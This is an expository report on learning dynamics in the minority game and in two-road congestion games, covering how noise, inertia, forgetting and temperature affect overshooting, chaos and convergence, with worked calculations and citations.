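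*Continuous time dynamics of the Thermal Minority Game* (Garrahan, Moro and Sherrington, 2000) explains why the return to the coin-flip level at high temperatures would be an artefact of short runs. All scores start at zero, and at a temperature T of 1,000, a lead of a few points leaves an agent almost indifferent between its rules. Its choice stays close to a coin toss until the scores drift about T points apart, which takes roughly N × T rounds with N agents. For 100 agents, this is 1,000 rounds at T = 10, 10,000 at T = 100 and 100,000 at T = 1,000. Cavagna and colleagues had waited 10,000 rounds, so their crowds had not settled at temperatures much above 100.

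Below the critical ratio, Challet, Marsili and Zecchina's equation holds only above a certain temperature. At lower temperatures, its steady state is unstable and the crowd enters what they called a turbulent regime.

In *Reply to Comment on "Thermal Model for Adaptive Competition in a Market"* (2000), Cavagna and colleagues accepted the point about run length and repeated the simulations with a waiting time of about a million rounds. The volatility no longer rose at high temperatures. They thought this made temperature more important, because any temperature above about 1 now did better than the original game below the critical ratio, given enough time. They rejected the averaging, arguing that replacing an agent's random choice with its average amounts to letting the agent play a blend of its two rules, which the game does not allow. Simulations at a temperature of 0.32 did not match the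 averaged equation.

Both sides therefore agreed that the first runs were too short at high temperatures, and that low temperatures are a special case below the critical ratio. They still disagreed about whether individual random choices have a lasting effect on the crowd.

Marsili and Challet later derived the equations again and agreed with the other group that they should include random terms, but found that how often each agent uses each rule still follows from the original calculation. Above the critical ratio, long-run volatility does not depend on temperature. Below it, random choices make agents' behaviour correlated, and volatility rises as temperature falls. Simulations with 160, 320 and 640 agents at a ratio of 0.1 agreed with the new equations.

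The initial scores mattered as much as the temperature. Garrahan and colleagues gave each agent a small random preference for one of its rules at the start, instead of setting all scores to zero. Without noise, the agents then did better collectively at every ratio tested than if they had chosen at random. The worst swings had come from starting all the rules with equal scores.

Marsili and Challet examine how the variance of the total load grows with the number of agents, N, when the number of possible signals is fixed. If agents start with no preference between their rules and nearly always use the best one, the variance grows with the square of N. If they start the same way but choose with enough randomness, it grows in proportion to N, as it would if they tossed coins. If they start with very strong preferences, it does not grow. In Coolen's simulations with 4,000 agents, the large swings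 appeared only if half of the initial gap between an agent's two scores was below about 0.24, on a scale where an update typically changes scores by an amount of order one.

This settled where temperature matters and in which direction, but left other questions open. Coolen noted that the two groups had defined the game differently, derived different equations for its random part and made conflicting statements about different forms of noise. The exact equations he reviewed give the game's long-run behaviour above the critical ratio. They are also exact below it, but there he could solve them only in limiting cases.

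The effect of noise depends on its form. In *Correlated adaptation of agents in a simple market*, Garrahan, Moro and Sherrington compare the 1999 formula with one in which an agent's error rate depends only on which rule leads, not on the size of its lead. Under the 1999 formula, mistakes become rare once one rule has a large lead. Under the alternative, an agent keeps making mistakes at the same rate, and volatility does return to the coin-flip level at high temperatures. Above the critical ratio, this persistent noise does harm, because volatility is lowest at zero temperature and rises with temperature. Coolen, Heimel and Sherrington, in *Dynamics of the Batch Minority Game with Inhomogeneous Decision Noise*, study both forms and attribute the benefit of noise to its damping of collective oscillations.

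Noise that fades does so slowly. With the 1999 scoring, 10,000 drivers at a temperature of 10 would need about 100,000 mornings, or 274 years, to settle. At first they would do about as well as drivers who chose by tossing a coin.

### Crowds and anticrowds

Hart, Jefferies and colleagues (2000), in *Generalized strategies in the Minority Game*, explain how random rule choice can push the volatility below 1. Two tables are opposites if they name different sides after every history. The agents using one table form a crowd, and those using its opposite form an anticrowd, so each member of the anticrowd always cancels one member of the crowd. If 15 agents use a table and one uses its opposite, their net effect is that of 14 agents who always move together.

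An example with 64 agents and a memory of two illustrates the argument. (The real game needs an odd number of agents, but 64 makes the arithmetic exact.) There are then eight clearly different tables, which form four opposite pairs. An agent with two randomly drawn tables has the highest-scoring one with probability 1 − (7/8)² = 15/64, so on average 15 agents use it. By the same reasoning, the other tables have on average 13, 11, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 users, in descending order of score. The best and worst tables are opposites, because one loses a point whenever the other gains one.

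Now suppose that each agent uses its lower-scoring table a quarter of the time. The best table loses users and the worst gains them.

| Opposite pair, by rank | Users if all follow their better table | Difference | Users if a quarter of choices go to the worse table | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 8th | 15 and 1 | 14 | 11.5 and 4.5 | 7 |
| 2nd and 7th | 13 and 3 | 10 | 10.5 and 5.5 | 5 |
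| 3rd and 6th | 11 and 5 | 6 | 9.5 and 6.5 | 3 |
| 4th and 5th | 9 and 7 | 2 | 8.5 and 7.5 | 1 |

Different pairs agree on half of the histories and disagree on the other half, so their movements are uncorrelated and their variances add. Without noise, the variance is 14² + 10² + 6² + 2² = 336, and the volatility is 336/64 = 5.25. If agents use their worse table a quarter of the time, every difference halves and the volatility falls to about 1.3. In general, using the worse table with probability θ multiplies the volatility by (1 − 2θ)², so in this example it drops below the coin-flip level once θ exceeds about 0.28.

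When people independently choose between their strategy tables at random, some leave the crowd and join the anticrowd, where their choices cancel those of others. Choosing left or right at random would only dilute the crowd.

Hart and colleagues compared the theory with simulations of 101 agents with a memory of two, and found good agreement up to θ = 0.35. Beyond that, the theoretical swings shrink to zero, but the simulated ones levelled off, because the theory uses the average number of agents using each table and omits the randomness of the agents' coin tosses. When agents chose between their tables by a fair coin, the number on one side had a standard deviation of about 4.5, slightly better than the 5.0 that results when agents choose a side by coin toss. The theory also assumes that a table's popularity follows its score, which holds only for short memories.

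A crowd and an anticrowd can also form from stubborn individuals. Yeung and Zhang describe a version from 1999, the evolutionary minority game, in which all agents share one table listing the side that won the last time each history appeared. Each agent follows the table with a personal probability p and otherwise does the opposite. An agent whose score falls too low draws a new p close to the old one. In simulations with 10,001 agents, when a win added as many points as a loss removed, the population split into agents who almost always followed the table and agents who almost always did the opposite, so evolution had removed most of the randomness from individual behaviour. When a win added only 0.97 times as many points as a loss removed, the agents instead gathered around p = 0.5, which is equivalent to tossing a fair coin.

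### Waiting for a large enough gap

Man and Chau, in *Incorporating Inertia Into Multi-Agent Systems*, tested inertia in the choice of table. An agent keeps its current table until that table's score falls behind the other's by more than a multiple of √(2t), where t is the number of rounds since the agent adopted the table. The scores of two equally good tables would drift roughly √(2t) apart by luck. The multiple depends on the agent's inertia I, which works like the confidence level in a statistical test and runs from 0.5 upwards. It is 0.25 at I = 0.6 and 1.28 at I = 0.9. After 50 rounds, √(2t) is 10, so an agent with I = 0.6 switches if its table is more than 2.5 points behind, and one with I = 0.9 switches if its table is more than 12.8 points behind.

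When an agent switches, it resets both scores to zero. With an odd number of agents holding two tables each, nothing is random after the initial deal.

Man and Chau simulated 501 agents from 150 different deals of strategy tables and measured 25,000 rounds after each crowd had settled. The agents had a memory of five, which put the ratio at 0.06, far below its critical value. Inertia of 0.6 or 0.9 cut the volatility sharply and removed the repeating pattern of rushes. With inertia of 0.53, the swings remained large, and the repeating pattern was stronger than in the original game, because agents with tied tables stayed where they were instead of tossing a coin.

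A short calculation predicts the inertia needed to stop the rush. In the original game with a memory of five, the scores become equal again about every 64 rounds, and the rush begins when agents switch to a table that has just moved two points ahead. The rush stops if agents ignore this gap after 64 rounds. The gap is 2/√128, or 0.18, of the expected drift, which corresponds to an inertia of about 0.57. The threshold depends on how agents estimate the drift, and it rose to about 0.81 when Man and Chau tried agents who estimate the drift from the scores they have seen.

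Inertia and temperature both work by keeping agents from rushing to the same choice at once. Man and Chau found that some levels of inertia also reduced volatility above the critical ratio. They describe temperature as helping on both sides of that ratio, but in simulations by Cavagna and colleagues, temperature helped only below the ratio.

Man and Chau attribute the improvement to variety. Agents reset their scores at different times, so the same table can be ahead for one agent and behind for another, much as if they had started with different preferences. Resetting alone is not enough, since agents with an inertia of 0.53 also reset their scores. Man and Chau did not test inertia without resetting, so their results do not show how much of the gain comes from inertia itself.

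In mixtures of inert and ordinary agents, inert agents with I = 0.9 always won more often than ordinary ones. Their win rate stayed close to 50%, while the ordinary agents kept rushing together and losing. Once about 60% of the crowd was inert, the repeating pattern disappeared and the ordinary agents began to do better too. The danger that alert drivers profit from everyone else's inertia did not appear here, but the ordinary agents only react quickly, and none of them anticipates the rush and goes the other way.

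Changing how agents score their tables can also reduce volatility, without noise or inertia. Man and Chau recount that Challet, Marsili and Zecchina had agents score each table by what they would have won by actually using it, which corrects the mistake in Agent 1's scoring. The correction is tiny for a single agent and shrinks as the crowd grows, yet volatility fell far below that of the original game. Marsili and Challet add that agents who make the full correction each keep one table permanently and reach a Nash equilibrium. Man and Chau consider this scoring unrealistic, since real people rarely know what they would have won with an option they did not take.

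### What the game leaves out

The minority game has no travel times. An agent on the crowded side loses one point whether the split is 51 to 50 or 100 to 1, although many later versions score by the size of the imbalance. We can still convert volatility into delay using the two identical roads described earlier, where the average trip exceeds 60 minutes by 40 × volatility / N minutes. For the 64 agents in the crowd and anticrowd example, this delay is 3.3 minutes without noise, 0.8 minutes if they use their worse table a quarter of the time, and 0.6 minutes if they choose roads by coin toss. In a much larger crowd with the same short memory, the delay would still be about 3.3 minutes without noise, but it would be close to zero with coin tosses.

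The two sides in the minority game are also identical, which roads seldom are. Suppose the second road is wider, so that its travel time is 20 minutes plus only 40 times its share of the drivers. The times are equal when a third of the drivers take the narrow road. If 40% take it, they need 52 minutes and the others need 44, but under the minority rule the drivers on the narrow road win.

Capacity in the minority game is also always half the crowd. *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Collective Dynamics in Competitive, Multi-Agent Populations and Networks* (Johnson and Hui, 2003) defines a broader family of games, including commuters choosing between two routes, in which capacity may vary from round to round. The fixed capacity hides a possible drawback of the calmest states, in which many agents are frozen. The lead of a frozen agent's preferred table grows as the game goes on. If that lead is 1,000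 points and each round can change it by at most two, the agent needs at least 500 rounds to switch tables after a road closes.

The game has no switching cost, although Man and Chau give the cost of changing as one reason people have inertia. Johnson and Hui add that agents see only the overall result and have no neighbours to learn from. Later versions fill some of these gaps. *Hypergraph Minority Game with Local Hyperedge Payoffs* (2026) lists extensions with more than two options, contrarian agents and networked agents, and in its own version agents compete in several small overlapping groups. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) replaces the lookup tables with language models.

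## Mathematical analysis of overshooting on two roads

Overshooting can occur without the lookup tables or short memories of the minority game. *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) studies drivers who choose between two roads using a learning rule common in computer science. One short equation describes the whole crowd, and from it we can calculate how strongly drivers must react before they overshoot, and how much noise or inertia would prevent this.

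### The learning rule

Under the rule, known as multiplicative weights, each driver keeps a weight for each road and picks a road at random with probability proportional to its weight. After each day, the driver multiplies each road's weight by (1 − ε)^t, where t is that road's travel time in minutes and ε is a small number called the learning rate. Drivers are assumed to find out the travel time on both roads, including the one they didn't take.

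On the two identical roads from the first section, a trip lasts 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on the road. If 60% take the first road, a trip lasts 68 minutes there and 52 on the second. A driver with ε = 0.025 then cuts the first road's weight by 2.5% sixteen more times than the second's, which multiplies the driver's odds of taking the first road by 0.975^16, or about 0.67. Those odds fall from 1.5 (60 to 40) to 1, so the next morning the driver is equally likely to take either road.

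All drivers start with the same weights and see the same travel times, so they all have the same probability x of taking the first road. Chotibut and colleagues assume infinitely many drivers, which makes x also the exact share of traffic on that road. Let b be the share at which the two roads take equally long. The first road then takes k(x − b) minutes longer than the second, where k is 80 + 80 = 160 on our roads. (The 20 minutes cancel.) The rule therefore multiplies the odds x/(1 − x) by (1 − ε)^(k(x − b)). Writing a for k × ln(1/(1 − ε)) and turning the odds back into a share gives the next day's traffic:

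x′ = x / (x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b))).

If x equals b, the exponential is 1 and x′ equals x. If the first road is too full, the exponential is larger than 1 and x′ is smaller than x. The number a measures how strongly the crowd as a whole reacts. It combines how much a road slows as drivers join it with how much a driver minds a minute's delay.

The second of these depends on psychology, but the first grows with the number of drivers. Each of the 50 drivers adds 1.6 minutes to the travel time on the road they choose. If 100 drivers used the same roads, k would be 320 and a would double, even though no driver had become more sensitive to delay.

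### The threshold

It is easiest to see when the crowd settles by following the logarithm of the odds, which falls by a(x − b) each day. Near equilibrium, a small deviation d in the share changes the log-odds by d/(b(1 − b)), so the next day's deviation is

d′ = d × (1 − a b(1 − b)).

If ab(1 − b) is below 1, the crowd approaches equilibrium from one side. If it is between 1 and 2, the crowd overshoots, but by less each day. Above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last. For identical roads b is 1/2, so overshoots grow when a exceeds 8. On our roads, a = 8 means drivers cut a road's weight by about 4.9% per minute. For the pair with one wider road, b is 1/3 and the threshold is a = 9.

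The table starts with 60% of drivers on the first of two identical roads.

| Day | a = 4 | a = 7 | a = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 42.7% | 31.1% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 55.4% | 81.3% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 46.0% | 9.2% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 53.0% | 93.1% |
| 6 | 50.0% | 47.7% | 7.1% |

Chotibut and colleagues proved that this pattern holds generally for identical roads. If a is at most 8, the crowd reaches the even split from any start except one with everybody on the same road. If a is above 8, the even split is unstable, and almost every start leads to the same two-day cycle. At a = 12, the first road carries 92.9% of traffic one day and 7.1% the next, and the average trip takes 89.5 minutes, compared with 60 at the even split.

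Every driver in this model already chooses a road at random, independently of the others. This randomness doesn't prevent the swings because all drivers change their probability of taking each road at the same time and by the same amount.

For every learning rate, however small, there is a number of drivers above which the crowd overshoots. If a is 6 and traffic grows by 40%, a rises to 8.4 and a crowd that used to settle starts to swing between the two roads.

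### Right on average and still costly

The long-run average share on the first road equals b, whether or not the crowd settles. The log-odds change by −a(x − b) each day, so their total change over many days is −a times the sum of the daily deviations from b. The log-odds stay within fixed limits, because a road with a very bad record is nearly empty and its record soon improves. The sum of the deviations therefore also stays within fixed limits, and the average deviation approaches zero as the number of days grows.

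So each road's average travel time equals the equilibrium time. At a = 12, a driver who took the first road every day would need 94.3 minutes on crowded days and 25.7 on empty ones, which averages 60. The drivers who adapt average 89.5 minutes, because most of them are on the crowded road each day. Computer scientists call this 29.5-minute difference regret, the gap between a learner's result and that of the best fixed choice. Multiplicative weights is popular because it guarantees that regret vanishes, but only if ε shrinks over time.

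The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost possible. On these roads it is exactly 1, because the only equilibrium split is also the best one. This would normally be reassuring, but it says nothing about a crowd that never reaches equilibrium. Chotibut and colleagues showed that the long-run cost, divided by the lowest possible cost, is

1 + V / (b(1 − b)),

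where V is the variance of the share across days. A share that averages b can't have a variance above b(1 − b), so the cost is at most twice the optimum, and on identical roads it approaches that limit as a grows. The formula applies to travel times proportional to traffic. On our roads the 20 minutes that nobody can avoid soften the ratio, and the worst case is 100 minutes against 60.

The factor of two also depends on travel time rising linearly with traffic. If it rose with the fourth power of traffic, putting everyone on one of two identical roads would make the average travel time 16 times what it would be with an even split.

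### Unequal roads and chaos

With unequal roads, the swings need not follow a simple pattern. Suppose the first road is the narrow one from the earlier example, with b = 1/3, and drivers react so strongly that nearly all take whichever road has the better total record. When everyone is on the narrow road, it is 80 minutes slower than the empty wide one. When everyone is on the wide road, it is 40 minutes slower than the narrow one. Two days on the wide road therefore cancel one day on the narrow road, and the crowd repeats a three-day pattern. The narrow road's average share is one third, as the proof requires.

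Chotibut and colleagues proved that a three-day cycle exists for every b other than 1/2 once a is large enough. By a well-known theorem, such a system with a three-day cycle also has cycles of every other length. It is also chaotic in the sense defined by Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke, which means there are uncountably many starting splits such that the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close together and then separate again, infinitely often. In simulations with b = 0.7, the crowd settled when a was low. As a increased, it fell into a two-day cycle, then a four-day cycle, and then behaved chaotically.

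Under Li–Yorke chaos, most starting splits may still lead to an ordinary cycle. Chaos is also not necessarily the worst outcome for drivers, because average travel time depends only on the variance of the split. In simulations by Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025, *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*), some chaotic crowds wasted less time than crowds in regular cycles.

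Multiplicative weights is one of a family of rules in which a learner balances past costs against a penalty for moving away from even odds. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021), in *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games*, proved that much of this family also overshoots when a is large and becomes chaotic on unequal roads, though the average split over time still matches equilibrium. They also found that under some of these rules, unlike multiplicative weights, the starting split can determine whether the crowd settles. Under one rule, with b = 0.61, a crowd settled at equilibrium when it started near one split but became chaotic when it started from another. For such rules, a calculation near equilibrium like the one above can't guarantee that the crowd will settle.

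A small change to the rule can also remove the problem. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, compared two versions. The first, used here, multiplies a weight by (1 − ε) to the power of the cost, and the second multiplies it by 1 − ε × cost. With the first version, even two drivers on two identical roads can end up in a two-day cycle, and unequal roads can produce chaos. They proved that with the second version, players in any congestion game reach an equilibrium, even if their learning rates differ.

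The second version requires ε × cost to stay below 1, because weights must be positive. The longest possible trip on our roads is 100 minutes, so ε must be below 0.01. Near the even split, a driver using this version reacts like one with a = 160ε/(1 − 60ε), which is less than 4 for every allowed ε. These drivers therefore cannot react strongly enough to overshoot.

### What noise does to the threshold

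The calculations in this part are this report's own. They add noise to the equation of Chotibut and colleagues.

**Inertia.** Suppose that each day a random fraction s of drivers reconsiders and the rest repeat their last choice. If f(x) is the share that the original equation gives, the new share is

x′ = (1 − s)x + s f(x).

Near equilibrium, each day now multiplies the deviation by 1 − s a b(1 − b), so on identical roads the crowd settles if s × a < 8. At a = 12, this requires fewer than two-thirds of drivers to reconsider on any one day. With s = 1/2, a share that starts at 60% goes to 45.6%, 52.2% and 48.9%, so the deviation roughly halves each day. Changing s doesn't move the equilibrium, whether or not the roads are identical. Even when s × a is too large for the crowd to settle, the share can't change by more than s in one day.

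**Random action.** Suppose instead that each driver ignores the weights with probability e and tosses a fair coin. If the weights give the first road probability p, its actual share of drivers is (1 − e)p + e/2. On identical roads, the imbalance that drivers react to is therefore 1 − e times the imbalance in p. The equation for p is the original one with a(1 − e) in place of a, so the condition becomes a(1 − e) < 8. At a = 12, e must be above one third.

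A small amount of this noise helps only slightly. At a = 12 and e = 0.1, the first road's share of traffic still alternates between about 15% and 85%, and the average trip takes 80 minutes. The threshold also depends on how drivers learn. It requires e to be above one half if drivers start each day's calculation from the split they observed, including the coin-toss choices, rather than from their own weights.

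On unequal roads, drivers who follow their weights can compensate for those who toss coins, but only up to a point. If 30% of choices are coin tosses, the tosses put 15% of all drivers on the narrow road. If that road should carry a third of traffic, the other drivers can supply the rest. But if it should carry only 10%, it will be too full even if all the other drivers take the wide road.

**Temperature.** Multiplicative weights uses the same formula as the thermal minority game, with travel times as scores and temperature T = 1/ln(1/(1 − ε)). Raising the temperature therefore slows learning, which agrees with the argument of Challet, Marsili and Zecchina that temperature sets the speed of the game. On our roads a = 160/T, so the crowd settles at the even split if T is above 20 minutes. Below that, it moves too fast to settle.

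Inertia, random action and temperature all work by weakening the shared reaction. Inertia multiplies it by s, and random action multiplies it by 1 − e.

### Forgetting

In the equation so far, a delay from a year ago counts as much as one from yesterday. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022), in *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games*, let drivers discount their accumulated record by a fraction σ each day before adding the latest travel times. At σ = 0 they remember everything, and at σ = 1 only yesterday counts. In terms of the log-odds L, the rule is

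L′ = (1 − σ)L − a(x − b).

They proved that forgetting can prevent chaos. When a is large enough, almost every starting point leads to a two-day cycle if b lies between (1 − σ)/(2 − σ) and 1/(2 − σ), and chaos still occurs if b lies outside this range. To avoid chaos at large a, drivers have to discount more than a third of their record each day if b = 0.4, and more than half if b = 1/3.

A crowd in a two-day cycle is predictable but still overshoots, and forgetting lowers the value of a at which overshooting starts. On identical roads, this threshold falls from 8 to 4(2 − σ), which is 6 for drivers who discount half their record. At a = 7, drivers who remember everything settle, while drivers who discount half their record swing between the roads indefinitely. Forgetting can also make the swings larger. At a = 12, discounting half the record widens the swing in a road's share of drivers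 from between 7% and 93% to between about 2% and 98%, and lengthens the average trip from 89.5 to about 97 minutes.

Forgetting also moves the resting point away from equilibrium towards an even split. For a narrow road with b = 1/3, σ = 1/2 and a = 6, the crowd settles with 37.6% of drivers on the narrow road, who need 50 minutes while the others need 45. They would do better to switch, but because the record fades by half each day, the recorded difference between the roads never grows large enough to move them.

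Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2023), in *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics*, point out that forgetful drivers behave exactly like drivers with full memory who also have a preference for randomising, which explains the pull towards an even split. They also argue that large values of *a* deserve attention, because people in laboratory games often react strongly to differences in payoff. The 2022 paper mentions estimates in double digits. Players in the same experiments consistently show some forgetting, but the amount varies greatly between games.

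### Mixed populations

The analysis so far has treated all drivers as identical, which might exaggerate the swings. Bielawski and colleagues (2025) divided drivers into groups that differ in how strongly they react and how likely they are to take each road at the start. Each group follows the original equation with its own a, and all groups respond to the same total traffic.

The crowd now has infinitely many equilibria, since any combination of habits that puts a share b of the traffic on the first road is one. The groups' starting habits and learning rates determine which equilibria the crowd can reach. Bielawski and colleagues proved that the crowd always settles if every group's a is below 8. If the roads are unequal and all groups react strongly enough, the crowd is chaotic however varied it is. The share of traffic on the first road still averages b over time, but a single group's average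 can differ from its equilibrium value.

They illustrated this with 999 groups of equal size, whose values of a ranged from 6 to 42 and whose starting habits varied widely. With b = 0.3, the crowd's behaviour was still chaotic after 20,000 rounds.

A formula in the proofs shows when variety helps. An equilibrium is stable if the average of a × x(1 − x) over all drivers is below 2, where a and x are each driver's own values. The factor x(1 − x) is largest for drivers who toss a fair coin and close to zero for drivers who nearly always take the same road, because a strong habit takes a lot of evidence to shift. If all drivers have the same a, differences in habit can only lower the average. Suppose half the drivers take the first road 90% of the time and the other half 10%. The even split is then stable for a up to about 22, compared with 8 if every driver tosses a fair coin.

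Variety can destabilise a crowd if the drivers without strong habits are also the ones who react most. With b = 0.3, a uniform crowd with a = 9 settles, because 9 × 0.3 × 0.7 is 1.89. A mixed crowd can have the same average a and the same 30% share on the first road if half the drivers have a = 16 and split evenly between the roads, while the other half have a = 2 and take the first road 10% of the time. For this crowd the formula gives 2.09, and small deviations grow.

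Differences in what drivers want damp the swings more reliably than differences in how fast they learn. De Sanctis and Galla found this in their simulated bar, and a short calculation with the present equation is consistent with it. Suppose that at a = 12 half the drivers like the first road enough to treat every trip on it as a minute shorter, and the other half feel the same about the second road. The gap between the two groups' log-odds then grows by 0.15 a day, regardless of traffic. After about 18 days, the first group would take its preferred road 79% of the time in balanced traffic, which meets the stability condition, and the swings start to die out.

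*Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events*, from 2026, adds a belief, shared by all drivers, about the danger of a rare disaster on one road. Drivers update this belief gradually, and it rises with traffic on that road. The equilibrium can then be stable while other starting points lead to cycles or chaos, which does not happen under plain multiplicative weights. Average traffic still converges to the equilibrium. The paper also cites a 2023 result that chaos persists when learning rates adapt over time. It does not model differences in belief between drivers, but suggests they would make the behaviour more complex still.

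### Chance that keeps a crowd swinging

Noise can also sustain swings that would otherwise die out. Galla (2009), in *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning*, studied two players who repeatedly play rock-paper-scissors and adjust their strategies after watching a batch of each other's moves. If the batches are infinitely large and the players forget fast enough, they spiral in towards playing each move a third of the time. With batches of ten moves or fewer, they keep circling. A small batch rarely matches the opponent's strategy exactly, so it pushes the players off course, and their tendency to circle on the way back amplifies these pushes. The fluctuations shrink only with the square root of the batch size.

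The noise in this example is in what the players observe rather than something they choose, and they respond to it as if it were information.

The same thing happens on two roads if the number of drivers is finite, as another calculation of this report's own shows. If each of N drivers takes the first road with probability one half, the actual split is slightly uneven by chance. All drivers see that imbalance and correct for it together. Near the even split, for a below 8 and a large crowd, the volatility, which is 1 for independent coin-tossers, is

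8 / (8 − a).

It is 2 at a = 4, where an infinite crowd settles almost at once, and 16 at a = 7.5. Drivers who follow this rule therefore never do better than drivers who choose a road by tossing a fair coin. Near the threshold they do much worse, even though the equilibrium is stable.

This makes the earlier thresholds for noise less reassuring. With random action, the volatility formula becomes 8/(8 − a(1 − e)). At a = 12, a coin-toss probability e just above one third stops the two-day cycle but leaves very large random swings. Volatility is 4 at e = 1/2 and falls to 1 only when every choice is a coin toss. A volatility of 4 adds about a second per trip for 10,000 drivers, but about three minutes for 50 drivers.

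### What the assumptions exclude

The analysis assumes infinitely many drivers, so random variation in their choices averages out and no single driver affects the traffic. Chotibut and colleagues extended their results on chaos and travel time to large finite crowds, and Palaiopanos and colleagues found cycles with only two drivers, so overshooting doesn't depend on this assumption. Clean convergence below the threshold does depend on it, because a finite crowd keeps fluctuating.

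The assumption of full information matters more. Drivers who know only the travel time on the road they took can update only that road's weight, so drivers on different roads would learn from different experiences. They would no longer share the same x, and this equation couldn't describe them. Without a common signal, synchronisation might be weaker, but these proofs don't establish that.

A model with a fixed learning rate does not cover drivers who become more settled with experience. If ε shrinks so that a falls as 80 divided by the square root of the number of days, a drops below 8 after 100 days. Chotibut and colleagues point out that the crowd may swing for a very long time before a falls far enough, and that this may never happen if the number of drivers also grows.

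Drivers in the model also never look for patterns. In the two-day cycle at a = 12, a driver who noticed that the crowded road alternates could take the other one and spend 26 minutes a day driving instead of an average of 89.5. Real commuters would probably notice within a couple of weeks, and if enough of them acted on it, they would break the cycle, as Arthur's simulated bar-goers did.

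## Proofs about inertia and random choice in congestion games

Drivers can keep overshooting forever if they all update their routes on the same morning, but not if they switch one at a time, because each selfish switch lowers a quantity called the potential. Theorists have used the potential to prove that crowds with inertia reach an equilibrium, and to calculate how drivers are spread across routes most of the time when they choose partly at random.

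### The potential function

Suppose three drivers choose between a narrow road, which takes 20 minutes times the number of drivers on it, and a wide road, which takes 10 minutes times the number of drivers on it. The potential is the sum of the travel times the drivers would face if they entered each road one after another. With two drivers on the narrow road and one on the wide road, the potential is 20 + 40 + 10 = 70.

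| Drivers on narrow and wide road | Time on narrow road | Time on wide road | Potential | Total driving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | – | 30 min | 60 | 90 min |
| 1 and 2 | 20 min | 20 min | 50 | 60 min |
| 2 and 1 | 40 min | 10 min | 70 | 90 min |
| 3 and 0 | 60 min | – | 120 | 180 min |

When one driver switches, the potential changes by exactly as much as that driver's travel time does. If all three are on the wide road and one leaves, that driver saves 10 minutes and the potential falls from 60 to 50. Rosenthal's 1973 proof that congestion games have equilibria uses this property. There are finitely many arrangements, and every selfish switch by a single driver lowers the potential, so a series of such switches must end where nobody can gain by switching.

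The potential is not the total driving time, since the first and third rows have the same total but different potentials. Marden, Young and colleagues (2009), in *Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games*, remark that the potential has little practical value as a measure of overall congestion.

### Two drivers who swap roads together

The argument fails when several drivers switch at once. Suppose two drivers use the two identical roads from the first section, where a trip takes 60 minutes alone and 100 minutes together. If they start on the same road and each takes whichever road would have been faster yesterday, both switch every day and never separate.

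A longer memory does not always help. Suppose each driver takes the road with the lower average time over all past days and stays on the same road when the averages tie. If all the drivers take road A on the first day, they all take B for the next two days, then A for two days, and so on. Each driver uses each road half the time, which matches the coin-tossing equilibrium on average, but every trip takes 100 minutes.

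Now suppose each driver who wants to switch does so only with probability 1/2, independently of the other. On any day they spend together, the chance that exactly one of them switches is 1/2, so they separate after two days on average. Neither then has a reason to move. With more inertia or less, they still separate but take longer, 5.6 days on average if each switches with probability 0.9 or 0.1. If both drivers decide by the same coin toss, they never separate, because they always make the same choice.

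### Joint strategy fictitious play with inertia

Marden, Arslan and Shamma (2009) proved in *Joint strategy fictitious play with inertia for potential games* that inertia has this effect in congestion games of any size. Their rule modifies fictitious play, an older method in which each player keeps a separate record of how often every other player has made each choice, and responds to those frequencies. With 100 drivers and ten roads, fictitious play would require each driver to average over 10^99 combinations of the others' choices.

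In the modified rule, a driver records one number per road: the average time the trip would have taken if the driver had used that road every day so far and everyone else had driven as they did. After day t, the driver updates the average V for each road:

new V = [t × old V + today's time on that road] / (t + 1).

Here t is the number of days already in the average, and a road's time includes the delay the driver would have added to it. The driver therefore needs to know the times on roads they didn't take, for example from a traffic report.

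If yesterday's road has the lowest average, the driver takes it again. If not, the driver switches to the best road with some probability, and otherwise stays on yesterday's road. This probability can differ between drivers and change over time, but it must stay between two fixed limits, both strictly between 0 and 1.

By the theorem, if no driver is ever indifferent between two routes, then with probability one the drivers eventually settle in an equilibrium where each takes the same route every day. The condition holds for 50 drivers on two identical roads but fails for 51, because a driver on the road with 26 cars would still be among 26 cars after switching.

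The dissertation behind the paper, Marden (2007), *Learning in Large-Scale Games and Cooperative Control*, gives a shorter proof for drivers whose memory fades, so that recent days count for more. Because of inertia, there is some chance that all drivers repeat their choices for so many days that the current traffic dominates every driver's record. Any driver who then wants to switch would benefit from switching alone. Inertia also gives some chance that exactly one driver switches, which lowers the potential. Repeating these two steps leads to an equilibrium. The chance that the whole sequence happens within a fixed number of days may be tiny, but it has a positive lower bound, so the sequence eventually happens.

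If drivers weigh all past days equally, their history becomes harder to outweigh as it grows. Marden shows that a pause in switching only has to outweigh the days since a driver last took the road with the best record.

He also calls inertia "simply a proof device". Simulations suggested to him that crowds can often settle without it, though not in every potential game. He left open whether the rule without inertia converges with more than two players. The theorem therefore shows that inertia is enough for convergence, and the example of the two drivers above shows that it is sometimes necessary.

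Marden's traffic simulation had 100 drivers and ten parallel roads, with travel times that rose with the square of the traffic. Drivers started on random roads, switched with probability 0.5 when another road had a better record, and gave each new day a weight of 3% in that record. The number of cars on each road fluctuated at first, then settled within the 200 days shown, with nearly equal travel times on all roads. Marden ran no comparison without inertia, and a 3% weight already makes drivers react slowly, so we can't tell whether inertia or the low weight steadied the traffic.

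In *Fictitious Play with Inertia Learns Pure Equilibria in Distributed Games* (2016), Swenson, Eksin and colleagues extended the result to players who are unsure about the state of the world and can exchange information only with their contacts in a fixed network.

### Log-linear learning

Log-linear learning uses random timing and random choice instead of inertia. Each day, one randomly chosen driver reconsiders while everyone else repeats yesterday's route. That driver picks a route with probability proportional to exp(−c/T), where c is the route's travel time given the others' current choices and T is the temperature. Borowski and Marden (2015) describe this as choosing the best option but occasionally making mistakes, which become exponentially less likely as the loss grows.

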